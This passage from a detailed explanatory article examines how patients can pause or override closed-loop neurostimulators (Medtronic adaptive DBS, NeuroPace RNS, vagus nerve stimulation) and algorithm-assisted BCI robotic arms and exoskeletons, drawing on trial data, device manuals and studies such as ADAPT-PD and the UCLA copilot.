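| Record an event | Patients whose clinician has set up events | The app stores the event and the current settings; stimulation does not change |
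| MRI mode | Patients about to have a scan | Adaptive therapy is unavailable; the patient selects a preset program or no stimulation |

When a patient presses "off", the app asks for confirmation, and Medtronic warns patients to talk to their clinician first because returning symptoms can become a medical emergency. The instructions for pausing the algorithm don't include this warning because stimulation continues during a pause.

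According to *Neural signal data collection and analysis of Percept™ PC BrainSense recordings*, a patient can switch between up to four presets. Switching could be a second way out of adaptive mode if the clinician has made one of the other presets a continuous program.

The handbook does not specify whether the buttons for raising and lowering stimulation work while adaptive therapy is running. The blogger with Parkinson's disease found that he could make small adjustments only in continuous mode. If that is true for other patients, anyone who wants slightly more current has to give up automatic adjustment.

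Event recording is a weaker control, but it can help the clinic correct the algorithm. Busch and colleagues used their patients' event markers to find periods of involuntary movement in the recordings. They also advise patients not to adjust the current or switch programs during the weeks of recording before adaptive stimulation, because such changes make the recordings harder to interpret. Patients therefore give up some control during those weeks in exchange for better settings later.

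The patient pauses the algorithm from a handset, which sends commands to the implant through a separate device called a communicator. The patient has to switch on both devices, unlock the handset, open the app and connect before the pause button is available. The implant works without either device, so someone who rarely uses them may not notice that one has a flat battery until they want to pause the algorithm.

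### A pause, minute by minute

Movement can corrupt the signal that the algorithm relies on. In one of the Berlin patients, Busch and colleagues confirmed that the reading rose during walking mainly because of electrical artifacts from the movement. The current rose with the reading. The device may also respond to a second implant's stimulation as if it were brain activity, so Medtronic instructs clinicians in its labeling not to use adaptive mode in anyone with more than one neurostimulator.

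Suppose a woman uses dual-threshold mode with these invented settings, all within the permitted ranges. Her current can vary between 1.8 and 2.8 mA, her thresholds are 1.0 and 2.0 microvolts (µV), and the onset duration is one minute. The ramps have their default durations. If those durations cover the full range between the current limits, the current rises by 0.4 mA a minute and falls by 0.2 mA a minute. Her clinician has chosen a fixed level of 2.2 mA during a pause.

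She has recently taken her medication and goes for a walk.

| Minute | Reading (µV) | Current (mA) | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | The reading is between the thresholds, so the current holds steady |
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.0 | She starts walking, and artifacts push the reading above 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | The onset minute ends and the current starts to rise |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | The current is still rising |
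| 4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | The current reaches its upper limit |
| 5 | 2.9 | 2.8 | Involuntary movements begin and add more artifacts |
| 6 | 2.9 | 2.8 | She presses pause |
| 7 | 2.3 | 2.2 | Stimulation is at the fixed level |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.2 | The movements ease and she sits down |
| 9 | 0.8 | 2.2 | The reading is below 1.0, but the algorithm is paused |
| 10 | 0.8 | 2.2 | The current stays the same |

The pause reduced her current by 0.6 mA, whereas switching stimulation off would have removed all 2.8 mA. Without either, the current would have stayed at its upper limit until the reading had been below 1.0 for a full minute. That could have taken a long time, because strong stimulation was causing the movements, and the movements were producing the false reading that kept stimulation strong. Busch and colleagues warn of this kind of feedback loop.

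Pausing can also keep the current from rising when her symptoms worsen. Later in the day her medication wears off, and the reading climbs to 2.6 because she really is getting stiffer. Starting from 2.2 mA, adaptive mode would bring the current to 2.8 mA in two and a half minutes, including the onset minute. If adaptive mode is still paused, the current stays at 2.2 mA. But if she has resumed it, her next walk can set off the same climb as before.

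Only clinicians can fix the underlying problem. For the Berlin patient, they began controlling both sides of the brain from the hemisphere with fewer artifacts, lowered the upper limit, and lengthened the onset duration to 3.6 seconds. A slightly longer onset duration would not help the woman in the example, because her walk lasted more than a minute, but an upper limit of 2.5 mA would have stopped the rise in current earlier.

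In single-threshold mode, the current can cross its whole range several times a minute, so a patient would have to judge from the general feel of the treatment whether to pause the algorithm.

In either mode, how well a pause works depends on the fixed stimulation level the device returns to. Participants in the trial returned to continuous settings on which they were already stable. Busch and colleagues suggest that their programming approach might also suit people new to deep brain stimulation, but those people would have a less thoroughly tested level to return to. The same might be true of someone who has spent years in adaptive mode while the disease advanced.

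### Patients who cannot use the handset

The FDA lists Medtronic's deep brain stimulation as contraindicated for patients who can neither operate the handset nor get help with it, meaning they should not receive the implant. For rechargeable implants, the rule also covers the charging equipment. The rule is not specific to adaptive mode, but it has an extra purpose there because the handset is how patients pause the algorithm between clinic visits.

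The pivotal trial had a matching exclusion: "Subject and/or caregiver were unable to utilize the patient programmer." Read literally, this would exclude a capable patient whose carer could not use the programmer, though the aim was presumably to ensure that at least one of them could. The trial's safety results therefore come from patients who could pause the algorithm themselves or had a carer who could.

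Neither rule specifies how quickly help must be available. A husband who can operate the handset may be at work when the patient needs him. The patient's own ability to use it can also change within a day, since slowness and tremor make a touchscreen hardest to use when stimulation is too weak. Over the years, Parkinson's disease may also impair memory and planning. A clinic that checks these abilities only before surgery could miss when the patient starts to need a carer for every pause.

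### What ADAPT-PD tested

The pivotal trial, ADAPT-PD, enrolled 85 people at ten centers in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and France. All already had a Percept implant and were stable on continuous stimulation. They spent about a month on their usual settings, then up to two months while clinicians adjusted the two adaptive modes, then a month on each acceptable mode. Participants knew when they had moved to adaptive stimulation, but not which mode they were using. They could then continue with their preferred mode for about ten months, and longer in an optional extension.

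Of the 60 people who entered the evaluation, 43 tried both modes in random order, 12 tried only dual-threshold mode and 5 tried only single-threshold mode. The main analysis covered 45 people, including 30 who tried both modes. It left out a separate group of 15 whose electrodes steered the current in a particular direction.

| Main group | Single threshold | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians could set up the mode | 43 | 46 |
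| Mode judged unacceptable | 8 (19%) | 6 (13%) |
| Entered the evaluation | 35 | 40 |
| Change in good "on" time per day | +0.6 hours | +1.3 hours |
| Met the revised goal | 79% | 91% |
| Met it, counting people who found the mode unacceptable | 64% | 79% |
| Preferred adaptive stimulation | 22 of 33 | 28 of 40 |
| Preferred continuous stimulation | 7 of 33 | 4 of 40 |

Good "on" time is time when treatment controls symptoms without causing troublesome involuntary movements. Participants recorded it in a diary every half hour for at least three days. Only dual-threshold mode exceeded the improvement of one hour a day that the FDA treats as clinically significant.

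Participants always had continuous stimulation first and knew when they switched to adaptive stimulation, so some of the improvement could reflect their expectations or changes over time. Before measuring the benefit, the trial also removed people for whom adaptive stimulation was going badly. An adaptive mode counted as unacceptable if it worked less well than continuous stimulation or had side effects that significantly interfered with the person's life. Because of these removals, the results are a fair guide for patients who have already settled into adaptive stimulation, but too optimistic for someone deciding whether to try it.

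The definition of success changed after the trial. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), the trial's main publication, reports that the original goal was for good "on" time to fall by no more than one standard deviation in at least half of the participants. The FDA objected that this cutoff, which depended on how widely the trial's own results varied, broke the assumptions of the planned statistical test and made a false finding of success more likely.

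The revised cutoff, a loss of two hours a day, was stricter than the original, but because the change came after the fact, the results could no longer support a formal test. Two hours is also twice the change the FDA considers clinically significant, so a participant could lose a noticeable part of the day and still count as a success.

When the analysis includes the people who found a mode unacceptable, the lower confidence bound is 46% for single-threshold mode, which is below the original goal of 50%, and 63% for dual-threshold mode. The evidence for dual-threshold mode is therefore considerably stronger.

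### Preference and departures

Medtronic's *BrainSense™ Adaptive DBS (aDBS) ADAPT-PD clinical trial overview* states that 98% of participants preferred adaptive stimulation, but in the trial's survey the figures were 67% for single-threshold mode and 70% for dual-threshold mode. The 98% corresponds to the 44 of 45 people who chose to continue with adaptive stimulation after the evaluation rather than return to continuous stimulation and leave the study. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a review, notes that excluding people who returned to continuous stimulation may have biased the results on tolerability and satisfaction.

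In total, four participants withdrew after completing the evaluation because they preferred continuous stimulation. Doctors withdrew two others, one whose symptoms were not controlled well enough by adaptive stimulation and one who had fallen after receiving higher stimulation and had no clear benefit from the adaptive mode.

Two of the eight Berlin patients also went back to continuous stimulation. One had only minor remaining symptoms and found the extra programming visits too burdensome. The other still had trouble walking, even though his own smartphone ratings of well-being and movement had been better on adaptive stimulation. His decision evidently depended on something those ratings did not measure.

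A preference for adaptive stimulation also does not measure a patient's sense of agency. Medtronic reports that common reasons for the preference relate to fluctuating symptoms, movement and side effects. A patient might choose a device that relieves their stiffness even though it makes them feel less in control of their body, or reject one that never made them feel less in control. ADAPT-PD used questionnaires on speech, sleep, quality of life and satisfaction, but its listed outcomes do not include a measure of agency.

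### How often people paused

Stanslaski and colleagues report that participants could pause adaptive stimulation at any time if they felt it was not working well. They then had to notify their clinician, who could adjust the settings and record any adverse event.

The FDA's summary reports use of the pause only as one of the actions taken to resolve side effects of stimulation. During the adjustment period, clinic records for 48 visits included a temporary pause or suspension, involving 25 of the 70 people in that phase. The number fell to 10 visits during the evaluation, 10 during the long-term follow-up and 5 during the extension. These figures do not distinguish pauses by patients at home from suspensions by clinicians in the clinic. They also omit the length of each pause and any pauses unrelated to side effects.

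The share of time that the algorithm was running puts a rough upper limit on how long participants could have paused it. During the evaluation, it averaged 97.2% in single-threshold mode and 98.6% in dual-threshold mode, which leaves about 40 and 20 minutes a day for interruptions of any kind. The figures varied widely around these averages, which exclude people who had already found a mode unacceptable. Still, the averages suggest that most participants who had settled into adaptive stimulation rarely left it for long.

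Some people may want to use adaptive and continuous stimulation at different times. In ADAPT-PD, one participant's switch to continuous stimulation at night was recorded as a protocol deviation. Outside a trial, the same switch could be a sensible use of the controls. One of the Berlin patients had adaptive stimulation paused for two days during a 35-day recording.

When it approved the feature, the FDA counted the pause among the measures that reduce the feature's risks, and noted that patients can always return to continuous stimulation. Doing so requires charged equipment and someone able to use it. Pausing is also often only the first step in managing side effects. During the adjustment period, 39 of the 70 participants had side effects related to stimulation, and the FDA advises clinics to offer prompt unscheduled visits. Reprogramming, changing modes or pausing resolved 127 of the 149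 stimulation-related events analyzed, which included those that occurred after adaptive stimulation began.

### Other adaptive systems

Newronika's AlphaDBS also adjusts the current within a range the clinician sets, but its adjustments don't depend on the signal crossing a threshold. *Case report*, about a patient whose walking improved with the system, describes an algorithm that adjusts the current once a minute in proportion to the recent strength of the brain rhythm. Changes at that pace could give a patient time to notice a problem and leave adaptive mode, if the patient has a way to do so.

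UCSF researchers programmed a much faster system that follows each step a patient takes. *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease* reports that the current moved between half and all of each patient's usual level, at an initial rate of 1.9 to 2.7 mA per 400 milliseconds. At that speed, a useful override would have to turn off adaptive mode altogether, as users of UCSF's earlier research version could.

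The FDA has approved adaptive deep brain stimulation only for Parkinson's disease, according to *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation*. Adaptive stimulation for depression or OCD therefore remains experimental in the United States, and the research protocol has to specify who may pause it and what happens next. During a pause, a fixed level of stimulation would usually be safer than none, because relapses can follow a sudden stop. But a participant whose mood is worsening may not use the handset, so the research team also needs a way to notice the decline and pause the algorithm.

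## Stopping responsive neurostimulation with a magnet

People with NeuroPace's RNS System can directly control stimulation only with a magnet, and have no handset for pausing the algorithm. Holding the magnet over the implant stops stimulation until they remove it. This is simpler than pausing an adaptive stimulator, but patients have to know when to do it, and most cannot feel the implant working.

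### From detection to stimulation

The implant records brain activity on up to four channels. According to NeuroPace's *RNS® System Programming Manual* (2026), the doctor can define up to four patterns for it to detect, two on each of two channels. Some detectors respond to waves or spikes of a particular frequency, size and duration. Another responds to any large change in the signal. It measures the length of the line the signal traces, which increases when waves get bigger or faster. It compares this length over the last few seconds with its usual value over the last minute or two, and registers a detection when the difference exceeds a percentage the doctor has set. At a setting of 50%, a signal that usually measures 100 units would have to rise above 150.

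After a detection, the implant delivers a therapy of one or two bursts of current and then checks the signal again. If the detected activity continues, it delivers another therapy, up to five in one episode. At the recommended starting settings, each burst lasts a tenth of a second, so a full episode of five two-burst therapies contains only one second of current.

NeuroPace advises doctors to set the detectors to respond early and accepts that this produces many detections. The number varies widely, but an implant often stimulates hundreds of times a day and sometimes more than a thousand. Few patients have nearly that many seizures, so most of the stimulation probably responds to brief abnormal activity that would not have led to one. A thousand two-burst therapies at the starting settings would total a little over three minutes of current.

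Doctors can cap the number of episodes the implant treats per day. Once it reaches the cap, it stops treating episodes until the count resets at a set time. If the cap is low and the detectors are sensitive, false detections could use up the day's treatments and leave an evening seizure untreated.

Only clinicians trained by NeuroPace program the implant. They first enable detection alone, then add stimulation after checking stored recordings to confirm that the implant is detecting the right activity. The software can simulate proposed detection settings on those recordings before the patient arrives. It also blocks any combination of settings that would exceed a fixed limit on charge density, the charge per unit area of electrode. That limit is 50 times the density in NeuroPace's example starting settings, so protection depends mostly on the clinician's judgment, as it does with Medtronic's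 adaptive stimulator.

Once stimulation is on, NeuroPace recommends a visit about every three months. Doctors can read uploaded data from anywhere, but they must hold a wand within about an inch of the implant to change its settings.

### Swiping and holding

NeuroPace's *RNS® System Patient Manual* (2025) describes two uses for the magnet. Patients can swipe it over the implant while counting to three to store a recording of brain activity for the doctor to review. They can also hold it in place to stop stimulation, which resumes when the magnet moves away. Otherwise, only the doctor can stop stimulation, by changing the settings.

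Patients cannot change what the implant detects, the strength of the current or the daily cap on stimulation, and they cannot request an extra burst. Their home monitor does not store the therapy settings.

Holding the magnet over the implant stops stimulation by default, but NeuroPace lets clinicians disable this, which leaves the patient with no way to stop stimulation between visits. Clinicians can also turn off the recordings that swiping the magnet triggers, though the implant still counts the swipes. At the recommended initial settings, the implant reserves space for only two magnet recordings, so a patient who swipes during three seizures before collecting the data may lose the first recording.

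Unlike the pause in adaptive deep brain stimulation, the magnet stops all stimulation. It works only while someone holds it over the implant. That would be tiring for an hour, but nobody can forget to turn stimulation back on, as could happen with the psychiatric stimulators that stayed off unnoticed. The magnet needs no charging, unlocking or wireless connection, so it is quick to use if it is within reach. Other magnets can also interfere, so NeuroPace warns patients to keep phones, speakers and magnetic bracelets at least four inches from the implant.

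A short interruption probably does less harm than it does in Parkinson's disease, because the benefit of RNS builds up slowly. *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Neuromodulation Across Neurological Disorders Toward Personalized Brain Stimulation*, a review, reports that seizures fell by about 44% after one year and 75% by the ninth. This suggests that stimulation gradually changes the brain as well as interrupting individual seizures, though patients who did badly may have left the study before the later measurements. Holding the magnet in place as a seizure starts would still block stimulation that might have interrupted that seizure.

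### The magnet for vagus nerve stimulation

Vagus nerve stimulation, an older treatment for epilepsy, also comes with a magnet. LivaNova, the manufacturer, describes the magnet's functions in *VNS Therapy® Magnet*. The device is normally open-loop because its generator stimulates a nerve in the neck at regular intervals. *Neurostimulation in Drug-Resistant Epilepsy* explains that some models can also respond to a rise in heart rate, which often accompanies a seizure.

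| | RNS | Vagus nerve stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Usual trigger for stimulation | Detected brain activity | A schedule, or in some models also a rise in heart rate |
| Swiping the magnet | Stores a recording | Gives an extra 7 to 60 seconds of stimulation |
| Holding the magnet in place | Stops stimulation, unless the doctor has disabled this | Stops stimulation |
| Removing the magnet | Automatic stimulation resumes | Scheduled stimulation resumes |
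| What the patient may feel | Usually nothing | Hoarseness, coughing or shortness of breath |

A person with a vagus nerve stimulator can therefore use the magnet either to pause stimulation or to add more. They might hold the magnet in place before singing or giving a speech, because stimulation affects the voice, and some people tape it on. If they feel a seizure coming, they or a carer can add a dose, which may stop or shorten the seizure, though LivaNova acknowledges that results differ from person to person. Constant or frequent extra stimulation could damage the nerve, and LivaNova tells patients not to exceed eight hours of continuous stimulation.

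The resemblance between the two magnets could cause mistakes. A carer who has learned to swipe for extra stimulation might do the same after the patient changes to RNS, but the swipe would only trigger a recording. If the hold function is on, a slow swipe might briefly withhold stimulation at the start of a seizure. Patients who change between the devices need new instructions, and so does anyone who might help them.

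### Stopping what nobody can feel

NeuroPace suggests that patients might hold the magnet in place if they think they feel the stimulation. Some do notice a brief tingling in the scalp or pain in the head, especially when they first use the system. Doctors can usually remove the sensation by changing the settings, but this also removes the patient's cue for using the magnet. Even patients who feel a burst can only prevent the next one, because a burst lasts a tenth of a second, which is too short for them to react and stop it.

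Patients may not feel some unwanted effects of stimulation, so they may have no reason to use the magnet. For example, stimulation can provoke an afterdischarge, a run of abnormal electrical activity that continues after the current ends. The doctor can see it on a recording and is supposed to adjust the settings to prevent it. The patient's best opportunity to object to a particular setting is in the clinic, where the doctor delivers test bursts before programming new settings and checks for afterdischarges and for changes in sensation or movement.

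Because patients cannot feel the implant working, they may also fail to notice when it stops. After certain faults it resets to what NeuroPace calls "Passive Mode", in which it no longer detects activity, stimulates or stores recordings. Reprogramming can reverse some resets, while others require a new implant. The patient may discover the problem only when seizures become more frequent or severe. NeuroPace therefore recommends collecting data from the implant at least once a day so that an alert can appear in the doctor's database, though someone at the clinic still has to look at it.

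Seizures can also make patients lose consciousness. This is a bigger problem for recording than for stopping stimulation, because patients would usually want the implant to act during a seizure. A person who loses awareness without warning cannot swipe the magnet at the start of the seizure, and may be too confused to swipe it promptly afterward. NeuroPace suggests that doctors consider turning off magnet recordings for patients who cannot apply the magnet before or immediately after a seizure.

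The magnet is harder to rely on when a patient suspects that stimulation is making their seizures worse. They would have to keep it in place from before the next seizure began, perhaps for days, and it could slip as soon as they lost consciousness. They need an urgent appointment. NeuroPace advises doctors to adjust stimulation if a patient reports an acute and unusual worsening of seizures.

A carer can use the magnet when the patient cannot, but a carer cannot feel the stimulation either. The carer sees the seizure, and holding the magnet in place during a seizure withholds the treatment. Carers therefore need to know that swiping the magnet is the usual response to a seizure and that holding it in place is for suspected side effects. Being able to use the magnet does not determine whether a carer has the authority to stop stimulation that the patient wants.

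For most patients, the doctor's review of the recordings is a more useful check on the algorithm than the magnet is. The review can catch stimulation the patient didn't feel, but it works over days or months and gives the recordings considerable influence over the patient's life.

### When recordings contradict the patient

An implant can record seizures that the patient does not report. *A dilemma electrographic seizure activity in the absence of clinically perceptible seizures* (Giles, Ivanisevic and Kurukumbi) describes a man in rural Virginia who asked for medical clearance to drive. He reported no seizures for more than two years, but recordings from his implant and from scalp electrodes showed multiple electrographic seizures, meaning seizures visible in the brain's electrical activity. The guidelines his doctors consulted had no recommendations about data from the implant.

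The man had accepted the implant as a treatment, and its data could now be used as evidence that he should not drive. His seizures might have been impairing him without his knowledge, which would endanger him and others. They might equally have been too brief or too localized to affect his driving. An electrical recording alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, so doctors would need to test whether his awareness or reactions changed during the seizures. The magnet gave him no control over this use of his data. He could decline to collect it, but then his doctor would have less information for adjusting his treatment.

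Doctors rely mainly on patients' own seizure counts, which may be inaccurate (Rafiuddin, Sheth and Chen, 2019, *Awareness of Seizures*), so they have good reason to consult the recordings. Recordings can also help show that a patient's symptoms are not seizures. In *Counsel Your Patients To Better Manage Their Epilepsy*, NeuroPace promotes a case in which clinicians used a patient's recordings to identify her prolonged dizzy spells as anxiety attacks. This could spare someone unnecessary epilepsy treatment. But the implant records only near its electrodes, so a quiet recording does not rule out a seizure elsewhere in the brain.

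Clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) have encountered similar disagreements. *New Ethical and Clinical Challenges in "Closed-Loop" Neuromodulation* (2021) presents scenarios based on cases from one center and groups their dilemmas under four themes: mismatches between recordings and symptoms, patients' concerns about what the device can do, opportunities and burdens for clinicians, and data ownership and access. The epilepsy specialists Vikram Rao and Manu Hegde discussed cases from their clinics at a seminar summarized in UCSF Decision Lab's *New ethical concerns in responsive neurostimulation*. Some patients found it therapeutic to see their experiences confirmed by the recordings, or to compare the two, but this can also lead patients to ask for more frequent reviews, which adds to clinicians' work.

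Some patients compared clinicians' access to recordings to mind reading, and their access to stimulation to mind control. The seminar's summary calls these comparisons misguided. The implant stores short stretches of electrical activity from a few places in the brain, and nobody can reprogram it without holding a wand close to the patient's head. The worry still has a reasonable basis, because somebody else chooses when the implant stimulates the patient's brain, and the patient cannot feel the stimulation or look up the settings at home. Explaining the wand and showing patients their settings at each visit would address more of that worry than reassurance alone.

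### AI that sorts the recordings

ECoG Assistant flags recordings for the doctor but does not control stimulation. Its model is static, so it does not learn from new patients. The doctor can turn it on in the web version of the database, but it is unavailable on the tablet that programs the implant.

The software's 93% detection rate excludes the 157 of 935 reviewed recordings (about one in six) on which the three specialists disagreed. In 54 of those, two of the three specialists saw a seizure, and the software flagged only 25. Counting the majority's judgment as correct would lower the overall detection rate to about 89%. The manual gives no false-alarm rate either, but NeuroPace reports that the software flagged 14 of the 103 recordings in which only one specialist saw a seizure.

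The magnet also cannot flag recordings that the implant has already erased to make room for new ones. In a sample report in the manual, only 13% of the long episodes were still available for analysis. A month with few flagged recordings could therefore mean fewer seizures, or only that the implant kept fewer recordings.

NeuroPace's instructions are inconsistent about how far ECoG Assistant should influence treatment. The manual lists the software among the tools that give doctors a starting point for choosing detection settings, but in an appendix NeuroPace warns that nobody has evaluated the clinical effect of using it to help change the implant's settings, and that doing so may affect safety and effectiveness. A doctor can reduce the risk by simulating any new detection settings on both flagged and unflagged recordings before programming them.

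## Sharing control of robotic arms and prosthetic limbs

People using a robotic arm can see it going wrong, unlike epilepsy patients who can't feel their implants stimulating, but they have difficulty telling it to stop. Engineers add an algorithm to help control the arm because the user's brain or muscle signals are weak and noisy, yet those same signals may be the user's only way to stop the algorithm.

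### Blending two commands

In shared control, the user's command and an algorithm's command together determine what the device does. The most fluid way to combine them is to blend them continuously. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give the common formula, a weighted sum:

output = (1 − a) × user command + a × algorithm command

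The commands can be speeds, forces or positions. The number a is the algorithm's share of control. At 0 the user has full control, and at 1 the algorithm does.

Suppose that −1 means full speed to the left and +1 means full speed to the right. The user steers left as hard as possible, the algorithm infers that they want the cup on the right, and a is 0.7. The output is 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 1 = 0.4, so the arm moves right at 40% of full speed. The user can't steer any harder because their command is already at its maximum. If they stop steering, the arm moves right even faster, at 70% of full speed. The user can stop the arm only if a falls to 0.5, and can move it left only if a falls below 0.5.

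A user in this position needs either a rule that lowers *a* when the two commands conflict or a separate veto channel that bypasses the formula.

Most blending systems vary a, usually by raising it as the algorithm becomes more confident about the user's goal. This works badly when the algorithm is confident and wrong. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a robotic arm that scores each object it might be heading for. The score is 0.3 times the agreement between the user's steering and the direction of the object, plus 0.7 times a measure of how close the object is. When the arm is almost touching an object, the closeness part is near its maximum of 0.7. Steering straight at the object then brings the score to about 1.0, but steering straight away still leaves it at about 0.4, because the arm's position counts for more than the user's steering.

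The researchers capped a at 0.8 so that the user always kept some influence, but a guaranteed minimum share of control doesn't ensure that the user can override the algorithm. In the example above, the arm could still move right at 60% of full speed under this cap.

Eighteen people tried the arm with a joystick. In one task, they had to reach between two objects to grasp a third behind them, but one version of the assistance had information only about the two in front. It kept steering toward one and then the other while users struggled to get past. "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" one of them said. Frustration averaged 5.3 on a seven-point scale, against 1.6 with the joystick alone, and nobody preferred this version. Users did eventually override the assistance, which the researchers attribute to the cap. A second version, which used a camera to find all three objects, caused little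 frustration.

Three of the 18 participants preferred the plain joystick to assistance in every task, even the one in which the algorithm knew the position of every object. The participants were young adults recruited on a university campus, and all could operate a joystick well. People with paralysis may accept more assistance, because they can often do much less with direct control.

### When the user's signal is the noisy one

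*Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of blended control with two people paralysed in all four limbs, who used implanted BCIs to move a robotic arm. They had two minutes to grasp blocks or a ball and carry them to a raised platform. Under direct control, without assistance, neither succeeded in any of 15 attempts. With blended control, the first participant succeeded in 13 of 15 and the second in 8 of 15. Their average difficulty ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 8.8 to 2.4 and from 7.8 to 3.2, respectively. The researchers did not tell them which mode was running, though the first participant had practised the tasks while the system was being developed.

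Muelling and colleagues set a minimum share of control for the user, adjusted to each person's ability. They also added a break-away rule, missing from the example with the cup, which raises the user's share when the two commands differ greatly. The rule works only if the user means to disagree, as is usually the case with a joystick. With a BCI, a large difference may mean only that the decoder has misread the user's brain activity, in which case the rule gives more weight to the less reliable command.

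*BlenDAgger* (2026), a newer method for training robots, gives the person more control when their action diverges from the algorithm's, when the algorithm is uncertain, or when the person pushes harder on the controls. It divides control separately for horizontal movement, height and rotation, so someone can correct a gripper's height without taking over its angle. It also shifts control gradually to give the person time to react. But its operators use a hand-held controller, and the strength of a command is a less reliable signal when it comes from a noisy decoder than from a hand.

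The assistance in Muelling and colleagues' study also overrode the users. It ignored a command to close the hand until the fingers were near a suitable grip, and after the hand had closed, it kept squeezing until the release command passed a threshold. In one later session, the first participant had to send a strong, continuous signal to let go. These measures make sense because both of that participant's failures in the block-and-ball task came from releasing an object too early. But the threshold would also delay someone trying to drop a hot cup.

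In 32 of 36 attempts with two blocks on the table, the second participant grasped the block the experimenter had named. Only one of the four failures happened because the algorithm chose the wrong block. That is encouraging, but the algorithm would have more chances to choose wrongly if there were more objects or if they were closer together.

### Handing over a whole subtask

The alternative to continuous blending is to let the user choose an action and the machine carry it out. For example, the user decides when the arm should reach for the cup, and the algorithm controls the whole reach. Farhadi and colleagues also describe an intermediate arrangement in which the user and the machine control different parts of the movement at the same time. The user might position a gripper while the robot controls its angle or grip.

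Handing over a subtask keeps the user and the machine from competing for control, because the user is not steering while the machine moves. It also requires less information from a weak signal. Crea, Nann and colleagues point out in *Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG … exoskeleton control* (2018) that an arm with seven joints, each limited to three positions, has 2,187 possible postures. No BCI at the time could transmit choices fast enough to steer such an arm joint by joint. Their exoskeleton, a motorized frame worn on the arm, divided taking a drink into subtasks such as reaching, grasping, lifting and putting the cup back. The user started each subtask, and a camera-guided algorithm worked out the path.

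When the machine takes over completely, the user loses fine control. If it selects the wrong cup, the user can't steer the arm away, and the only immediate remedy is to cancel the action. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that such systems can complete tasks effectively, but that users have preferred more control.

Recent research is moving toward letting users hand larger tasks to the machine. An editorial from February 2026, *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, describes a system by Douglas and colleagues in which several users coordinate several robots, with options ranging from direct control to naming a goal. More automation reduced the users' workload without reducing accuracy. But the larger the task, the more the machine can do before the user notices a misunderstanding.

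### The UCLA copilot

The best-known recent example, a scalp-cap BCI from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), uses both approaches. Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues described it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. It has two AI copilots, one for a cursor and one for a robotic arm. Only one of the four people who tested it was paralysed.

In the cursor task, participants had to reach a target within 24 seconds and hold the cursor on it for half a second. According to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, the copilot improved the paralysed participant's performance 3.9-fold and that of the others 2.1-fold. The copilot is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Study co-author Sangjoon Lee explains in *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (Hart, 2025) that the system infers the user's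 intent from the surroundings, the nature of the task, the history of control and the decoder's current output.

In the cursor task, the copilot's mistakes had limited consequences. The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* describes a screen with one target at a time. A trial failed only when time ran out, so a bad guess by the copilot could waste time but not select the wrong item. On a real computer, a bad guess could open the wrong file or send an unfinished message.

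The user steered the robotic arm only in the horizontal plane. The algorithm lowered the arm as it approached a block or a target, and picked up or put down a block whenever the arm came within 2.54 cm (an inch) of the center of an available block or target. The user did not confirm these actions first, and the supplement describes no command for cancelling them. After each pick or placement, the arm waited at least five seconds before starting another, which gave the user some time to steer away.

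A user could therefore correct a mistake only afterward, by returning to the misplaced block, letting the arm pick it up again and steering it to the right place. This was possible in the task with four blocks, but not in a simpler task with one block, where placing the block anywhere ended the trial.

An earlier version gave the user's steering more influence. In four of the paralysed participant's seven attempts at the four-block task, the arm acted only if the nearby block or target also scored highest on a formula that included the user's steering direction. Twice the arm reached a target but failed to place the block, delaying the task by 18.4 and 10.7 seconds, and once it picked up the wrong block. The later version relied on position alone, so steering across one block on the way to another could trigger an unwanted grasp.

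The supplement's figures for the one-block task are less dramatic than the headlines.

| Participant | Successes without the copilot | Successes with the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed participant | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First unimpaired participant | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Second unimpaired participant | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Third unimpaired participant | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

Everyone improved, but the paralysed participant still failed in more than two-thirds of his attempts. UCLA Samueli emphasizes the four-block task, which he could complete only with the copilot. The results also come from people whose brain signals suited the system. The researchers stopped working with two other paralysed volunteers after one day because they could not decode the volunteers' attempted leg movements well enough, though other mental actions might have worked.

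In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, the biomedical engineer Eduardo Fernández calls the study a preliminary proof of concept, with a single patient and tasks that do not simulate daily life. He also says the AI helps without taking control away from the user. That description fits the steering but not the grasp, which the arm began and finished by itself.

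### A glance to the side

A separate veto works best when the user controls its signal more reliably than the signal that drives the device. For people who cannot use their hands, the more reliable signal often comes from eye movements. Electrooculography (EOG) uses electrodes beside the eyes to detect deliberate glances to the left or right. In *Enhancing brain-machine interface (BMI) control of a hand exoskeleton using electrooculography (EOG)*, Witkowski, Cortese and colleagues (2014) added EOG to a brain-controlled hand exoskeleton to make grasping safer and more reliable.

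In 2016, Surjo Soekadar and colleagues took a hand exoskeleton controlled by brain signals and eye movements out of the laboratory. It closed a paralysed hand when a sensor cap detected the user's intention to grasp, and a sideways glance opened the hand again or stopped it from closing. People with tetraplegia used it to eat and drink in a restaurant. The University of Tübingen's *neurorobotic hand exoskeleton restores grasp function to quadriplegics* states that large clinical trials are still needed.

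Crea and colleagues' arm exoskeleton allows a direct comparison of the two signals in seven able-bodied men.

| Signal | Correct detections | False alarms | Average time to start an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain rhythm | 64.7% | 17.0% | 2.75 seconds |
| Eye movement | 94.3% | 5.7% | 1.49 seconds |

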